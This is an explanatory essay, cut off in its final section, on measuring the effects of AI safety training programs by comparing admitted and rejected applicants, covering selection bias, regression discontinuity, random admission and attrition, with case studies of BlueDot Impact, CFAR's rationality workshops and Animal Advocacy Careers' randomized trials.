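# Comparing Accepted and Rejected Applicants to Measure What AI Safety Training Programs Achieve

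## What a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants measures

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several dozen training programs prepare people to work in it. Nonprofits run most of them, and AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run a few. The programs vary widely in what they require and offer. BlueDot Impact teaches an introductory course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the course's early 2023 round, which took about four hours a week, with eight weeks of reading and online discussion followed by a four-week project. MATS, a research fellowship, gives its fellows twelve weeks with a mentor from an AI company or research institute. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $15,000 stipend, housing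 and a $12,000 computing budget for each fellow. Both are field-building programs, a term that covers any course, bootcamp, fellowship or advising service meant to bring people into a field or help them advance in it.

The fellowships reject most applicants. MATS accepted 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants, 126 offers and 63 people on a waitlist. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest on research, technical and soft skills. Mentors then ranked those who got through. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, puts the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3%, but expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from such programs in 2026.

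Limited capacity explains many rejections, but not all. Żurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, presumably because too few applicants meet their standards. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 essay, divides rejected applicants into four groups: near-misses who would have been a good fit, people who need more preparation, people who applied to the wrong track, and long shots.

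Programs usually describe their results with a placement rate. Constellation, which runs the Astra fellowship, reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That figure doesn't show how many of those people would be in the field if Astra had never existed.

### BlueDot Impact's count

BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and made 342 offers. The course cost roughly £440 per student. *2022 AI alignment course impact*, a post from May 2024, estimates from the application forms that 18 of the 342 (5%) were working on AI safety when they got their places. BlueDot Impact then searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, surveyed the alumni in January 2024, and counted 123 people working more or less full-time on AI safety by that point. The post gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

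Of the 105 additional people, 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot Impact compared their earlier plans with their later careers and survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though the post's conclusion credits the course with all 20. The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot Impact claimed that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work once there, not that it caused them to enter the field.

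The cost per new AI safety worker depends on that division. Teaching 342 students at £440 each cost about £150,000, which is around £1,400 per new worker if the course produced 105 of them, or £7,500 if it produced 20.

The before-and-after count would measure the course's effect correctly only if the number working in the field would have stayed at 18 without the course, which nobody believes, including BlueDot Impact. The participants had sought out a course on AI alignment and almost all were still outside the field, so the number could rise much more than it could fall. Jobs were also becoming easier to find, and BlueDot Impact said in 2024 that graduates now had far more opportunities. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for evaluators, makes the same point about vocational training. A trainee's income may rise after a course because of the trainee's own efforts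 or a change in the labor market, so the rise alone does not show that the course caused it.

BlueDot Impact's figure of 20 is a more serious attempt. It implies that 103 of the 342 people, or 30%, would have been working on AI safety by early 2024 anyway. The true share could be higher or lower. The method assumes that nearly everyone with no career plan in January 2022 would have stayed out of the field and that everyone with a tentative plan would have entered it, but people are unlikely to be so predictable. Some without a plan might have found the field another way, particularly after ChatGPT came out that November, and some with a tentative plan might have dropped it if they had been rejected from the course. The survey answers don't settle the question either, since alumni can only guess what they would have done without the course.

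### The gap and its two parts

The counterfactual is what would have happened to a participant without the program. The World Bank handbook defines a program's impact as the difference between a person's outcome with the program and the same person's outcome without it at the same moment. Let Y be 1 if a person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision and 0 if not. Y(1) is the outcome if the program admits the person, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both terms, because each applicant either gets in or doesn't.

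An evaluator therefore has to find other people whose outcomes can stand in for the missing outcome. Rejected applicants are the obvious candidates because they wanted to join the same program at the same time, filled in the same form, and are already known to the program by name. Yet none of the 17 AI safety programs that one evaluator audited in 2026 had published a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants.

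Three averages are enough to show what a rejected-applicant comparison picks up:

- A₁ is the share of admitted applicants who are in the field at 18 months.
- A₀ is the share of those same admitted applicants who would have been in the field had the program turned them away.
- R₀ is the share of rejected applicants who are in the field at 18 months.

An evaluator can count A₁ and R₀ but not A₀. Subtracting A₀ and adding it back splits the observed gap in two:

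A₁ − R₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − R₀)

The first bracket is the program's effect on the people it admitted. The second is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if the program did nothing, because the two groups would have had different careers anyway. The equation holds by arithmetic for every program and every comparison group, so people disagree only about how large the selection bias is.

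Suppose that eighteen months after a fellowship made its decisions, 60% of the people it admitted are in the field, compared with 40% of all rejected applicants and 55% of the near-misses, the rejected applicants who ranked just below the last person admitted. The admitted group is 20 percentage points ahead of all rejected applicants and 5 points ahead of the near-misses. If the near-misses did as well as the admitted people would have done without the program, then A₀ is 55%, the program's effect is 5 points, and the other 15 points of the larger gap are selection bias. But the admitted group also includes the strongest applicants, who might have done better than the near-misses even without the program. If A₀ is really 59%, the effect is 1 point.

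The measured effect also depends on the choice of 18 months. Suppose the fellowship brings someone into the field at 12 months who would otherwise have arrived at 24. This person counts fully towards the effect at 18 months but not at all at 30. A comparison at one date therefore mixes people who would never have entered the field otherwise with people who would have entered later anyway, the two groups BlueDot Impact tried to distinguish. Repeating the count at several dates would help to separate them.

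### All rejected applicants, and near-misses

Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected takes the least work of any design but gives the weakest evidence. It gives the right answer only if A₀ equals R₀, which requires that selection was unrelated to anything that affects applicants' later careers. The comparison will usually overstate the program's effect, because reviewers favor people with research experience and a clear commitment to the field, and such people tend to find jobs in it even without the program. An evaluator can adjust for degrees, publications and previous jobs, but not for what a reviewer noticed in an interview but didn't record.

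The comparison can also underestimate a program's effect. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions that ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, has a separate rejection letter for overqualified people. A program that turns away its most advanced applicants, or prefers undecided newcomers, may be rejecting some of the people most likely to enter the field without its help.

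Restricting the comparison to rejected applicants who nearly got in removes much of the problem. It then requires only the narrower assumption that these applicants would have done about as well as those admitted if the program had rejected both. Żurek's account of selection makes this fairly plausible. Even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, and reviewers who face thousands of applications have little time for each. Noise in the ranking reduces the expected difference between the last applicant admitted and the first one rejected.

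Comparing admitted applicants with near-misses still tends to overstate the program's effect, because the average admitted applicant ranks well above the average near-miss. Evaluators can reduce this error by comparing the near-misses with only the last few people admitted. They should also define a near-miss before looking at any outcomes, since using the next 10 names instead of the next 50 can change the answer.

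Two things push the estimate down instead. One is substitution, in which rejected applicants get similar training elsewhere, so the comparison is between two programs. The other is help that the program itself gives to people it rejects. According to the same essay on rejection letters, Horizon's career accelerator invites the best of the applicants it turns down to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts them on lists of recommended candidates. If this help works, those applicants' outcomes no longer show what would have happened without Horizon.

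### Regression discontinuity

Regression discontinuity makes the reasoning behind near-misses exact. The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced it in 1960, though *Waiting for Life to Arrive*, Cook's history of the method, dates Campbell's invention to 1958. They were studying whether merit awards changed students' later academic lives, including their career aspirations and whether they went on to postgraduate programs. Comparing winners with everyone else would have mixed the effect of the award with the effect of the ability that earned it. But students received an award only if they scored at or above a certain mark on a test, and those just above and just below that mark have nearly the same ability. If later outcomes climb gradually with the score and then jump at the mark, the award is the natural explanation for the jump.

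Economists paid little attention to the idea until the late 1990s. *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics* (Lee and Lemieux, 2010) is still a useful guide to it. Most of what follows, which applies the procedure to a fellowship, draws on that guide.

The evaluator first needs the running variable, the score or rank that decides who falls on which side. Call it X. It has to be the number the program actually used, recorded at the time. The cutoff, c, is the lowest score that earned a place. In the simplest case a person with X at or above c gets in and a person below c does not, which D records as 1 or 0. The evaluator then fits a line through the outcomes:

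Y = α + τD + βX + ε

Here α is the starting level, β is how much the outcome rises with each extra point of score, and ε is everything else about the person. Evaluators want to estimate τ, the size of the jump at the cutoff. Most let the slope differ on the two sides of the cutoff.

Suppose the same invented fellowship scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone at 70 or above. At 18 months, 55% of near-misses within five points of the line are in the field, compared with 58% of people admitted within five points of it, a gap of 3 percentage points. But the admitted group also scored about five points higher on average. Suppose that, on each side of the line, the share who enter the field rises by 0.4 percentage points with each extra point of score. The difference in scores then accounts for 2 of the 3 percentage points, leaving a jump of 1 at the line. A plain near-miss comparison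 is in effect a regression discontinuity that assumes the slope is zero, and Lee and Lemieux show that this assumption biases the estimate when it is wrong.

The five points on either side are the bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which applicants are included in the comparison. A narrow bandwidth keeps the two groups similar but leaves few people to compare, especially in a program that admits 30 at a time. A wide one includes more people but relies more on the assumed shape of the line, and a curve mistaken for a straight line can look like a jump or hide one. Thistlethwaite and Campbell already recognized that the method extrapolates, because their test scores came in intervals and they had no students exactly at the cutoff. Lee and Lemieux find no general solution and advise evaluators to try several reasonable bandwidths and shapes, and to put more trust in a result that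 stays roughly the same across them.

The comparison is valid only if everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly with the score, with no jump at the cutoff. Lee and Lemieux explain when to expect this with the example of an exam that carries a scholarship for a mark of 50%. Suppose half the questions are so easy that anyone who checks their answers is sure to pass, but only the abler students know about the scholarship and bother to check. Students who barely fail then all come from the less able group, while those who barely pass come from both groups, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scholarship. If the questions are instead hard enough that checking can't guarantee a pass, the abler students still score higher on average, but luck partly determines which side of 50% a borderline student lands on. Lee and Lemieux show that as long as people cannot control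 their score precisely, assignment close to the cutoff is as good as random, even if they can influence their score by working harder.

Applicants to a fellowship seldom know the cutoff or control their score precisely enough to land just above it, so manipulation by reviewers is the greater concern. A reviewer who wants a particular candidate and knows the cutoff will be 70 can raise a 68 to a 71. The group just above the cutoff then includes candidates whom reviewers had reason to favor, which makes the estimate of the program's effect too high.

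There are two standard checks for whether scores were adjusted around the cutoff. One is to count applicants at each score. If the cutoff is 70, and 20 people scored 68 or 69 while 60 scored 70 or 71, somebody has probably been raising scores to get applicants in. The other is to compare what the program knew about applicants before it scored them, such as degrees and earlier publications, just above and just below the cutoff. If these traits jump at the cutoff, the comparison of later outcomes can't be trusted either. Neither check is conclusive. Upward and downward adjustments can cancel out in the count, and the second check covers only recorded traits. In a small cohort, both may miss real manipulation.

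The version described so far is the sharp one, in which the chance of getting a place goes from 0 to 1 at the cutoff. Many programs would need the fuzzy version, where crossing the line only raises the chance. Some people above it decline, some below it get in through a late vacancy, and in a program with several rounds the score may decide no more than who gets an interview. The evaluator then measures two jumps and divides one by the other:

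effect of taking part = jump in outcomes ÷ jump in participation

If clearing the line raises participation from 10% to 60% and the share working in the field by 4 percentage points, the estimated effect of participation is 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8 percentage points. This estimate applies to compliers, the people who take part if they clear the line but not otherwise. It is valid only if nobody would take part after falling short but not after clearing the line, and if clearing the line affects careers only through participation. An interview that led directly to a job offer would break the second condition.

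Both sharp and fuzzy designs estimate a local effect, meaning the effect on people near the cutoff. The effect on the strongest applicants may be quite different. They might gain more, because they make better use of a good mentor, or less, because they would have found a job regardless. Lee and Lemieux point out that the estimate is an average over everyone who had some chance of scoring near the cutoff, with more weight on those most likely to. Noisier scoring therefore makes the estimate cover a wider range of applicants, which is relevant to AI safety programs. Even so, the estimate is more useful for deciding whether to add ten places to a program than for deciding whether the program should exist.

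### Random admission and random waitlists

A lottery removes the need for any assumption about scores. The program selects the applicants it is willing to admit, draws names from that group for the available places, and compares winners with losers. Before the draw, the two groups differ only by chance, so A₀ and R₀ are equal on average and the expected selection bias is zero. Lee and Lemieux describe such an experiment as a special case of regression discontinuity in which the running variable is a random number. Since a random number is unrelated to anyone's career, the slope is flat, and the evaluator can simply compare the groups using everyone in the draw, not just people near the cutoff.

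A waitlist design compares people who have an offer with people still waiting for one. Its credibility depends on how the program orders the list. If offers go out in random order, the design is equivalent to a lottery. If they go out by rank, it is a near-miss comparison and needs the near-miss assumption. The comparison weakens as people on the list get their places. People who expect a place may also put off other plans while they wait, which would make the program look more effective than it is during that time.

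Some people who win places in a lottery won't attend. Dropping them from the comparison would reintroduce selection bias, because people who decline or quit differ from people who stay, and the same kinds of people can't be identified among the losers. The usual remedy is to estimate the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in outcomes between everyone who received an offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they took part. This understates the program's effect on participants. If 80% of those with offers attend, nobody else does, and the intention-to-treat effect is 4 points, then the effect on those who attended is 4 ÷ 0.8, or 5 points, provided an offer does nothing for people who decline it. BlueDot Impact's 2022 percentages have the right denominator for an intention-to-treat estimate, because they are shares of all 342 people offered places. The organization says it did not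 know who attended that year. However, the course turned away only 108 applicants, and BlueDot Impact does not report what they did afterward.

Admitting applicants at random removes systematic bias from the comparison, but the estimate can still be far off. With a few dozen people in each group, chance alone may produce a gap larger than any plausible effect. Differential attrition, the loss of people from follow-up at different rates in the two groups, can also make the groups less comparable. Applicants who lost the draw have less reason to answer a survey from a program that rejected them, and those who do reply may be the ones who stayed interested in the field.

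Even a perfect lottery compares admission with rejection, which is not quite the same as comparing the program with no program. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says rejection discourages some people so much that they give up on AI safety altogether. If rejection drives away people who would have continued had they never applied, the gap between admitted and rejected applicants includes harm the program did to those it rejected, and an evaluator who treats the whole gap as benefit will overestimate the program's benefit.

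## Rationality workshops in 2011 and 2012: turned-away applicants, then random admission

The earliest known attempts at this kind of comparison near the AI safety field predate most of today's training programs. In 2011 the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ran a one-week "minicamp" on rationality. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit founded in 2012, carried on the workshops. These events taught habits of thinking, working and dealing with other people rather than AI safety, though CFAR hoped to help people who might go on to contribute to it. Both organizations followed applicants who had not been given a place, to try to find out whether the training changed people's lives.

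### The 2011 minicamp

The minicamp had 25 places. Applicants who passed the first screening but not the last became the control group. Both groups filled in a long anonymous survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, and the organizers planned to repeat it a year later to see which group had improved more. They chose a year because they expected better social skills and career plans to take time to affect income.

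The organizers also marked the rejected applicants who had come closest to getting in. If these near-misses later resembled the participants more than the other controls, selection would be a good explanation for any lead the participants had, whereas if they resembled the other controls, the camp would be a more likely explanation. This is a crude form of regression discontinuity, and the organizers sensibly recorded who the near-misses were before they knew any outcomes. But the comparison would have relied on very few people, and an anonymous survey would have needed some kind of code to distinguish the near-misses.

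In 2011, the organizers published an exit survey of the participants, taken on the last day. On a scale from zero to ten, the median answer was 10 for whether participants were glad they had come, 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently because of the camp, and 7 for whether they had become better at forming accurate beliefs.

One unconvinced reader suspected that participants were confusing a week among impressive people with becoming more impressive themselves. Another asked for evidence of a kind that a Christian retreat could not produce just as easily. Comparing participants with rejected applicants can't provide that evidence, because the rejected applicants stayed at home. To find out whether the curriculum mattered, an evaluator would have to send the control group on some other retreat.

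A third reader said that "control group" was a borderline description unless the organizers had chosen the group at random from a larger pool of suitable candidates. One week of training probably affects the following year much less than a person's own qualities do. The reader argued that if the participants did better than that group, this would mainly show that the organizers were good at spotting people who were about to do well.

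The organizers agreed that the groups differed. They had discussed random admission but decided to take the 25 people they most wanted for the first attempt. They argued that the comparison would still be informative because they had not selected specifically for growth potential. Younger applicants, for example, were less likely to get in because they had fewer accomplishments, although they probably had more room to grow.

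They were right to worry most about growth, because a difference in how much the two groups would have changed without the camp would have biased the comparison. A difference in starting income or happiness would not by itself have done so, since both groups took the survey at the start.

But selecting people for something other than growth can still produce groups that grow at different rates. Applicants with impressive accomplishments may already be on a steeper path than their peers, which would make the camp look more effective than it was. The organizers' own example suggests the opposite bias, because if the controls were younger, more of them were probably about to leave university and start earning. If the participants' incomes would have risen by $5,000 without the camp and the controls' by $9,000, a camp that added $4,000 to each participant's income would seem to have achieved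 nothing. The reply therefore gives a reason to doubt the direction of the bias, but no reason to think it was small.

As the institute prepared to repeat the camp in 2012, it still had nobody to run the follow-up and hoped to hire an assistant to do it. The one-year comparison seems never to have appeared.

### Random admission in 2012

The organizers had said they would try random admission if the first camp went well, and CFAR did so the next summer. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, the 2012 announcement, lists two three-day camps and one eight-day camp in the San Francisco Bay Area. CFAR randomly assigned some of that summer's applicants, admitting 15 and keeping 17 as controls.

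CFAR surveyed both groups before the workshops and again about a year later, and asked their friends to fill in a survey about them. It also interviewed people beforehand on intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned, but dropped this measure because the scores were unreliable. Besides the randomized groups, CFAR surveyed other people who attended that summer and a comparison group recruited from Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning. A full report could therefore have shown how much the results of randomized and non-randomized comparisons differed for the same workshops and questions.

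The first results appeared in a fundraising post in December 2013. Income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen after a year. CFAR called the study low-powered, meaning it had little chance of detecting a realistic effect, but still counted these results as some evidence that the workshops had not improved those outcomes. One reader praised CFAR for running the trial but complained that CFAR seemed to ignore the bad news. CFAR replied that it had never expected the trial to settle much. It had asked a few people many questions to find hypotheses worth testing later, and had assumed that any result near the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would probably be a fluke.

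In a footnote to *2015 Longitudinal Study*, a report on CFAR's next study, Keys (2015) writes that the 2012 trial also found significant gains on brief measures of emotional stability and general self-efficacy (the tendency to see problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them). Both gains passed a 1% threshold, meaning that chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time if the workshop had no effect. Keys doesn't give the sizes of the gains there, and warns that having a small sample and many outcomes makes false positives more likely and tends to inflate whichever effects turn out significant.

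### Why significant results from 32 people are usually exaggerated

The inflation occurs because an estimate has to be large to count as significant in a small study. The 2015 study provides enough information to estimate that minimum size in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

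Let s be the standard deviation of people's changes over the year. With 15 people in one group and 17 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their average changes, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

s × √(1/15 + 1/17) ≈ 0.35s

In 2015, self-efficacy rose by 0.16 standard deviations among 123 people, which Keys reports as 1.99 times the standard error. These figures imply that s was about 0.89, so the standard error in the 2012 trial would have been about 0.32. With 32 people, a difference has to be 2.75 times its standard error to pass a 1% threshold, so the workshop group had to gain at least 0.87 standard deviations more than the controls. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 81st percentile.

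If the true effect was 0.16, the trial had about a 2% chance of finding a significant difference, and any significant gain it found would have been at least five times the true effect. For emotional stability, which rose by 0.13 in 2015, the smallest significant gain would have been 0.53, about four times as large. Significant results from larger studies are less exaggerated because smaller estimates can pass the threshold.

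These numbers assume that all 32 people answered both surveys and that scores varied as much in 2012 as later. If some people dropped out, or if the brief measures used in 2012 were noisier, the minimum would be higher. The figure of 0.16 is also uncertain, since the 2015 study had no control group. The 2012 gains may still have been real, but if the true effect was modest, their size could not have been a good guide to it.

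A separate problem is that CFAR did not say how many outcomes it tested. If the workshop had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, testing 24 would produce two or more results past the 1% threshold about 2% of the time, and testing 100 would do so about 26% of the time. Self-efficacy and emotional stability probably rise and fall together, which makes two chance results more likely. CFAR also measured self-efficacy differently in the two studies, so the second replicated the self-efficacy result less closely than the shared name suggests. In 2012, CFAR counted agreement with "I feel like my life is stuck" as a self-efficacy question, but in 2015 it treated it as a separate measure of well-being. That answer improved by 0.31 in the later study, almost twice as much as the self-efficacy scale.

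Small samples also limit what the disappointing results can show. On the same assumptions, an estimate of zero for happiness would have been compatible with a true gain of up to half a standard deviation. The 2015 study found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which the 2012 trial would almost certainly have failed to detect.

### The results CFAR did not write up

In its December 2013 fundraising post, CFAR promised details soon, including a much larger number of negative results. About a year later, a critic pointed out that CFAR's website still advertised groundbreaking randomized trials, none of which it had published. CFAR conceded that it should not be making that claim and said it was a bit embarrassed about the missing write-up. In the discussion of the 2013 post, CFAR had said that it had not yet written up a smaller experiment either, and blamed a small and overbooked team.

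By December 2015, CFAR had still not published the full results of the 2012 trial. Someone from a 2012 control group said this was disappointing and made them trust the new data less. CFAR replied that it had considered the study too small to be informative, that failing to publish it had been a mistake, and that it would post the numbers soon. Another former control, who had still never attended a workshop, offered to take part in a further follow-up.

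The control participant's distrust was reasonable. Readers had learned of three outcomes from a fundraising post and two more from a footnote, and could not tell how many others had been measured. With the complete list, they could have judged whether two significant gains were surprising. A weak study can also become useful when combined with others. Pooling ten trials of the same size and design would have cut the standard error for self-efficacy from 0.32 to 0.10. Organizations would have to publish the uninteresting trials too, because an average of only the impressive ones would exaggerate the effect. As a remedy, one reader of the 2015 study suggested announcing the measures and the planned analysis before collecting any data.

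### The 2015 study without a control group

CFAR had talked of running another randomized trial in 2015, but the list of its surveys that it posted that December did not include one. The study it published instead covered everyone who attended its four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015 and agreed to answer questions. Keys reports that 196 people completed a survey shortly before their workshop and 135 of them completed another about a year later. Random admission would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year. That would have been especially expensive for CFAR, which used the surplus from its workshops to pay for its basic operations.

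The study found significant improvements on 13 of 24 measures. The largest were in how people approached projects (0.45) and whether they felt that their emotions helped them (0.41). Income, hours worked and performance on a reasoning puzzle did not change significantly. Keys advises putting less weight on answers about emotions and about planning for obstacles (one of the questions behind the project score), because the workshop taught people which answers were desirable. A control group that stayed at home would not have solved that problem. CFAR was also collecting ratings from participants' friends, which might have helped.

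A control group would have helped test whether these people were improving anyway. Keys tried to rule that out in other ways. Most of the traits that rose after the workshop don't normally rise during people's twenties. Conscientiousness does, but usually by about 0.03 a year, compared with 0.24 in the study. The time between the two surveys ranged from 190 to 564 days, and people who had waited longer had not improved more. This is decent evidence against steady growth, but weaker evidence against a quick recovery, in which people sign up when life is going badly and are back to normal within six months whether or not they attend.

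The study had little evidence on whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. Keys asked CFAR's staff to rate this on a scale from −10 to 10, and five people replied, with answers ranging from −4 to +3 and an average of 0.4. Randomly chosen controls would have made the poll unnecessary, because they would have applied at similar points in their lives and recovered at the same rate.

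People who didn't answer the second survey were a smaller worry. If none of them had changed, the true gains would be 69% of the reported ones. For the last two workshops, CFAR followed up with non-respondents until the response rate reached 88%, and the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample.

CFAR did gain a great deal of precision. The standard error for self-efficacy fell to about 0.08, a quarter of what it would have been in the 2012 trial, partly because the sample was larger. If CFAR had randomly split 196 applicants into two equal groups and heard back from 69% of each, the standard error would have been about 0.15, too large to detect a gain of 0.16. The study's overall score, which combined the measures that had improved, rose by 0.54 standard deviations of the change in that score. The randomized version would have had an almost nine in ten chance of detecting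 an effect if the workshop had caused all of that rise, and about a one in three chance if it had caused half.

CFAR gave up a fair test of whether its workshops had any effect in exchange for a more precise measure of how participants changed. That was defensible if CFAR wanted to know which of its participants' traits were changing, but it was probably the wrong choice if CFAR wanted to know whether to keep running workshops.

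CFAR had an example of how a comparison without randomization can mislead. In a 2013 survey of Less Wrong readers, those who had attended a workshop scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had not on growth mindset, the belief that one can change in important ways. In the later study, people who had not yet attended scored higher than those alumni, and the workshop produced no significant change. Keys takes this as some evidence that people with a growth mindset are more likely to attend, but notes that the study could not rule out an effect as large as 0.21 standard deviations.

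For the new study, CFAR had considered comparison groups that were easier to arrange, including rejected applicants, newsletter subscribers and Less Wrong readers, but decided against them. Accepted applicants who couldn't attend for several months would have been more similar to the participants, but there were too few of them. Using rejected applicants would have repeated the selection problem of 2011. Following them would still have shown whether people who wanted to attend a workshop improved over the next year without one, and CFAR would not have had to turn away anyone it wanted to admit.

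## Animal Advocacy Careers and EAGx: two studies with control groups

CFAR's randomized admissions in 2012 involved only 32 people, and CFAR never published the full results. Animal Advocacy Careers, founded in 2019 to help people find work in the animal advocacy movement, later ran two randomized trials with 455 applications in total. It registered both trials in a public archive and released its data. One trial tested a career advising call and the other an introductory online course, which are closer to what AI safety programs offer than CFAR's workshops are.

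### Refusing half the applicants at random

The calls lasted about an hour and resembled those that 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, and local effective altruism groups had offered for years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to help others as much as possible using the best available evidence. The course ran for about nine weeks, covered animal advocacy, effective altruism and career strategy, and ended by helping participants write a career plan. In *Careers advising calls and an online course about impact-focused animal advocacy*, Harris (2020) announced that both services were free and described the course as suitable for people new to the subject.

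Half of the applicants to each service received an invitation, and the other half received an email apologizing that the organization could not provide the service. Of the 134 people who applied for a call, 68 were invited and 62 had one. Of the 321 who applied for the course, 161 were invited. Of those, 120 completed at least a tenth of the course and only 42 finished all of it.

Animal Advocacy Careers rightly included everyone it had invited who gave usable answers, whether or not they took part. The results are therefore intention-to-treat estimates, and those for the course include many people who did little or none of the work. The effect on those who finished could be much larger.

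### What people reported after six months

Applicants answered a survey six months after applying, and Animal Advocacy Careers turned the answers into four scores. Three covered attitudes (such as which causes people thought most important), career plans, and career-related behavior (such as applying for a job or starting a new one). The fourth came from a single question about how much good people expected to do.

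Neither the calls nor the course had a noticeable effect on attitudes. Applicants invited to a call scored 1.05 points higher than rejected applicants on behavior and 0.48 points higher on expected impact. Applicants invited to the course scored 0.67 points higher on career plans. Those invited to a call scored higher on career plans by a similar amount, but the difference was not statistically significant in that smaller trial.

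These points mean little by themselves, so Animal Advocacy Careers translated them into numbers of people. The gain in behavior came mostly from several changes that about an extra one in ten people reported, including a new role that they thought would help animals, or a deliberate and substantial change in how much they donated or volunteered. An extra two in ten people had changed which nonprofits they supported. The course's gain in career plans was roughly equivalent to an extra two in ten people making small changes to their long-term plans and somewhat fewer making small changes to which job they meant to apply for next. The gain in expected impact was equivalent to a quarter of the people invited to a call moving up one step on the answer scale, for instance from no real change to somewhat higher impact.

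An effect on one person in ten would be large for an hour's conversation, but the trial could not measure an effect of that size precisely. If 20% of the rejected applicants and 30% of the invited ones had found a new role, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference would run from about −5 to 25 percentage points, even if all 134 had answered. Few of the differences on individual questions were statistically significant, and Animal Advocacy Careers warns against taking them literally.

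The combined scores are less noisy, but the studies could still reliably detect only large effects on them. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. If all applicants had answered, it would have been about 0.5 standard deviations for the calls and 0.3 for the course, compared with about 1 for CFAR's 32 people. With answers from 60% of applicants, it rises to about 0.6 for the calls and 0.4 for the course. A single call would have to change people a great deal to have an effect that large.

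Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reanalyzed the data with different methods. It found effects of similar size but with wider uncertainty, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers replied that its own supplementary regressions made it somewhat more confident that the services had caused the differences. The reanalysis shows that the case for the services depended on the choice of method, though not that the services failed. The result was already weakened by a serious problem with missing answers.

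Animal Advocacy Careers was a little disappointed by the result on attitudes, but argued that someone can already have the right attitudes and not know of a good career path. That is plausible, though the wording of the questions could also explain the result. The questions about plans, behavior and expected impact asked people what had changed in the past six months, while the attitude questions asked only what they thought now. People who had received free career help may have been more inclined to remember changes and report them to the organization that had helped them. A wish to be polite would therefore raise the first three scores and leave the attitude scores unchanged, as would real career changes.

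### Why missing answers can create a false effect

Random assignment made the two groups in each trial similar at the start, but it could not ensure that the people who answered the second survey six months later were similar too. Many applicants in both groups never completed that survey, and more of the refused applicants dropped out than the invited ones. A commenter who had helped with the trials considered this a substantial problem, and recalled that the remaining invited and refused applicants also differed in traits measured before the services began. The services could not have changed those traits, so the differences probably came from who had stopped answering.

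This is differential attrition, which can mislead. Suppose a service that has no effect invites 100 applicants and refuses another 100. In each group, 40 people change their career plans for unrelated reasons. Among the invited, 32 of the 40 who changed their plans reply to the survey, as do 48 of the 60 who didn't, so the survey correctly shows that 40% of this group changed their plans.

Suppose most of the refused applicants who changed their plans have moved on and ignore the email, so that only 18 of those 40 reply, along with 42 of the other 60. Then 30% of the refused applicants who reply have changed their plans, so the useless service appears to have raised the share by 10 percentage points. The error could equally go the other way. If the refused applicants who reply are mainly the keenest ones, say 30 who changed their plans and 30 who didn't, the share among them is 50% and the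 service seems to have done harm.

A regression can adjust for differences in traits that the organization recorded at application, such as familiarity with effective altruism, but not for a new job or disappointment at being rejected, either of which could lead someone to stop answering. Supplementary regressions like those Animal Advocacy Careers ran therefore offer only limited reassurance.

### Lee bounds

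The same commenter suggested a more cautious approach, which the economist David Lee published in 2009. Lee's method calculates how high or low the effect could be given the missing answers, rather than a single estimate.

Another invented trial has 100 people in each group. Of the 80 invited applicants who reply, 36 (45%) have changed their career plans. Of the 60 refused applicants who reply, 18 (30%) have changed theirs, so the gap is 15 percentage points.

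Lee's method assumes that anyone who would reply after a refusal would also reply after an invitation. If so, about 60 of the 80 invited respondents are people who would have replied either way, and the other 20 replied only because they had been invited. Those 60 are the right people to compare with the refused respondents, but nobody can tell which 60 they are. The evaluator therefore calculates the two extremes:

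- If the 20 extra respondents had all changed their plans, removing them leaves 16 of 60, or 27%. The effect is then −3 percentage points.
- If none of the 20 had changed their plans, removing them leaves 36 of 60, or 60%. The effect is then +30 percentage points.

The true effect lies between those bounds, and allowing for chance would widen the range further. The 15-point gap is compatible with a small negative effect. If 70 of the refused applicants had replied, and 30% of them had again reported a change, the evaluator would remove only 10 people and the bounds would narrow to 7 and 21 points.

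The bounds cover only people who would reply whether they were accepted or rejected. They also depend on the assumption about who replies, which can fail. For example, someone who drops out of a course after one session may be too embarrassed to answer a survey that they would have answered if they had been rejected. The commenter also pointed out that the bounds tend to be very wide when attrition is substantial. Reanalysis can't recover the missing answers, but the commenter thought that Animal Advocacy Careers might still be able to reach almost everyone in both groups by paying fairly large rewards for a further survey.

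### Looking people up on LinkedIn

Animal Advocacy Careers also used LinkedIn to follow up on applicants, including those who had ignored its emails. In late July or early August 2021, between 7.5 and 13 months after people had applied, it compared their current roles with the ones they held when they applied. It considered the results promising for both services.

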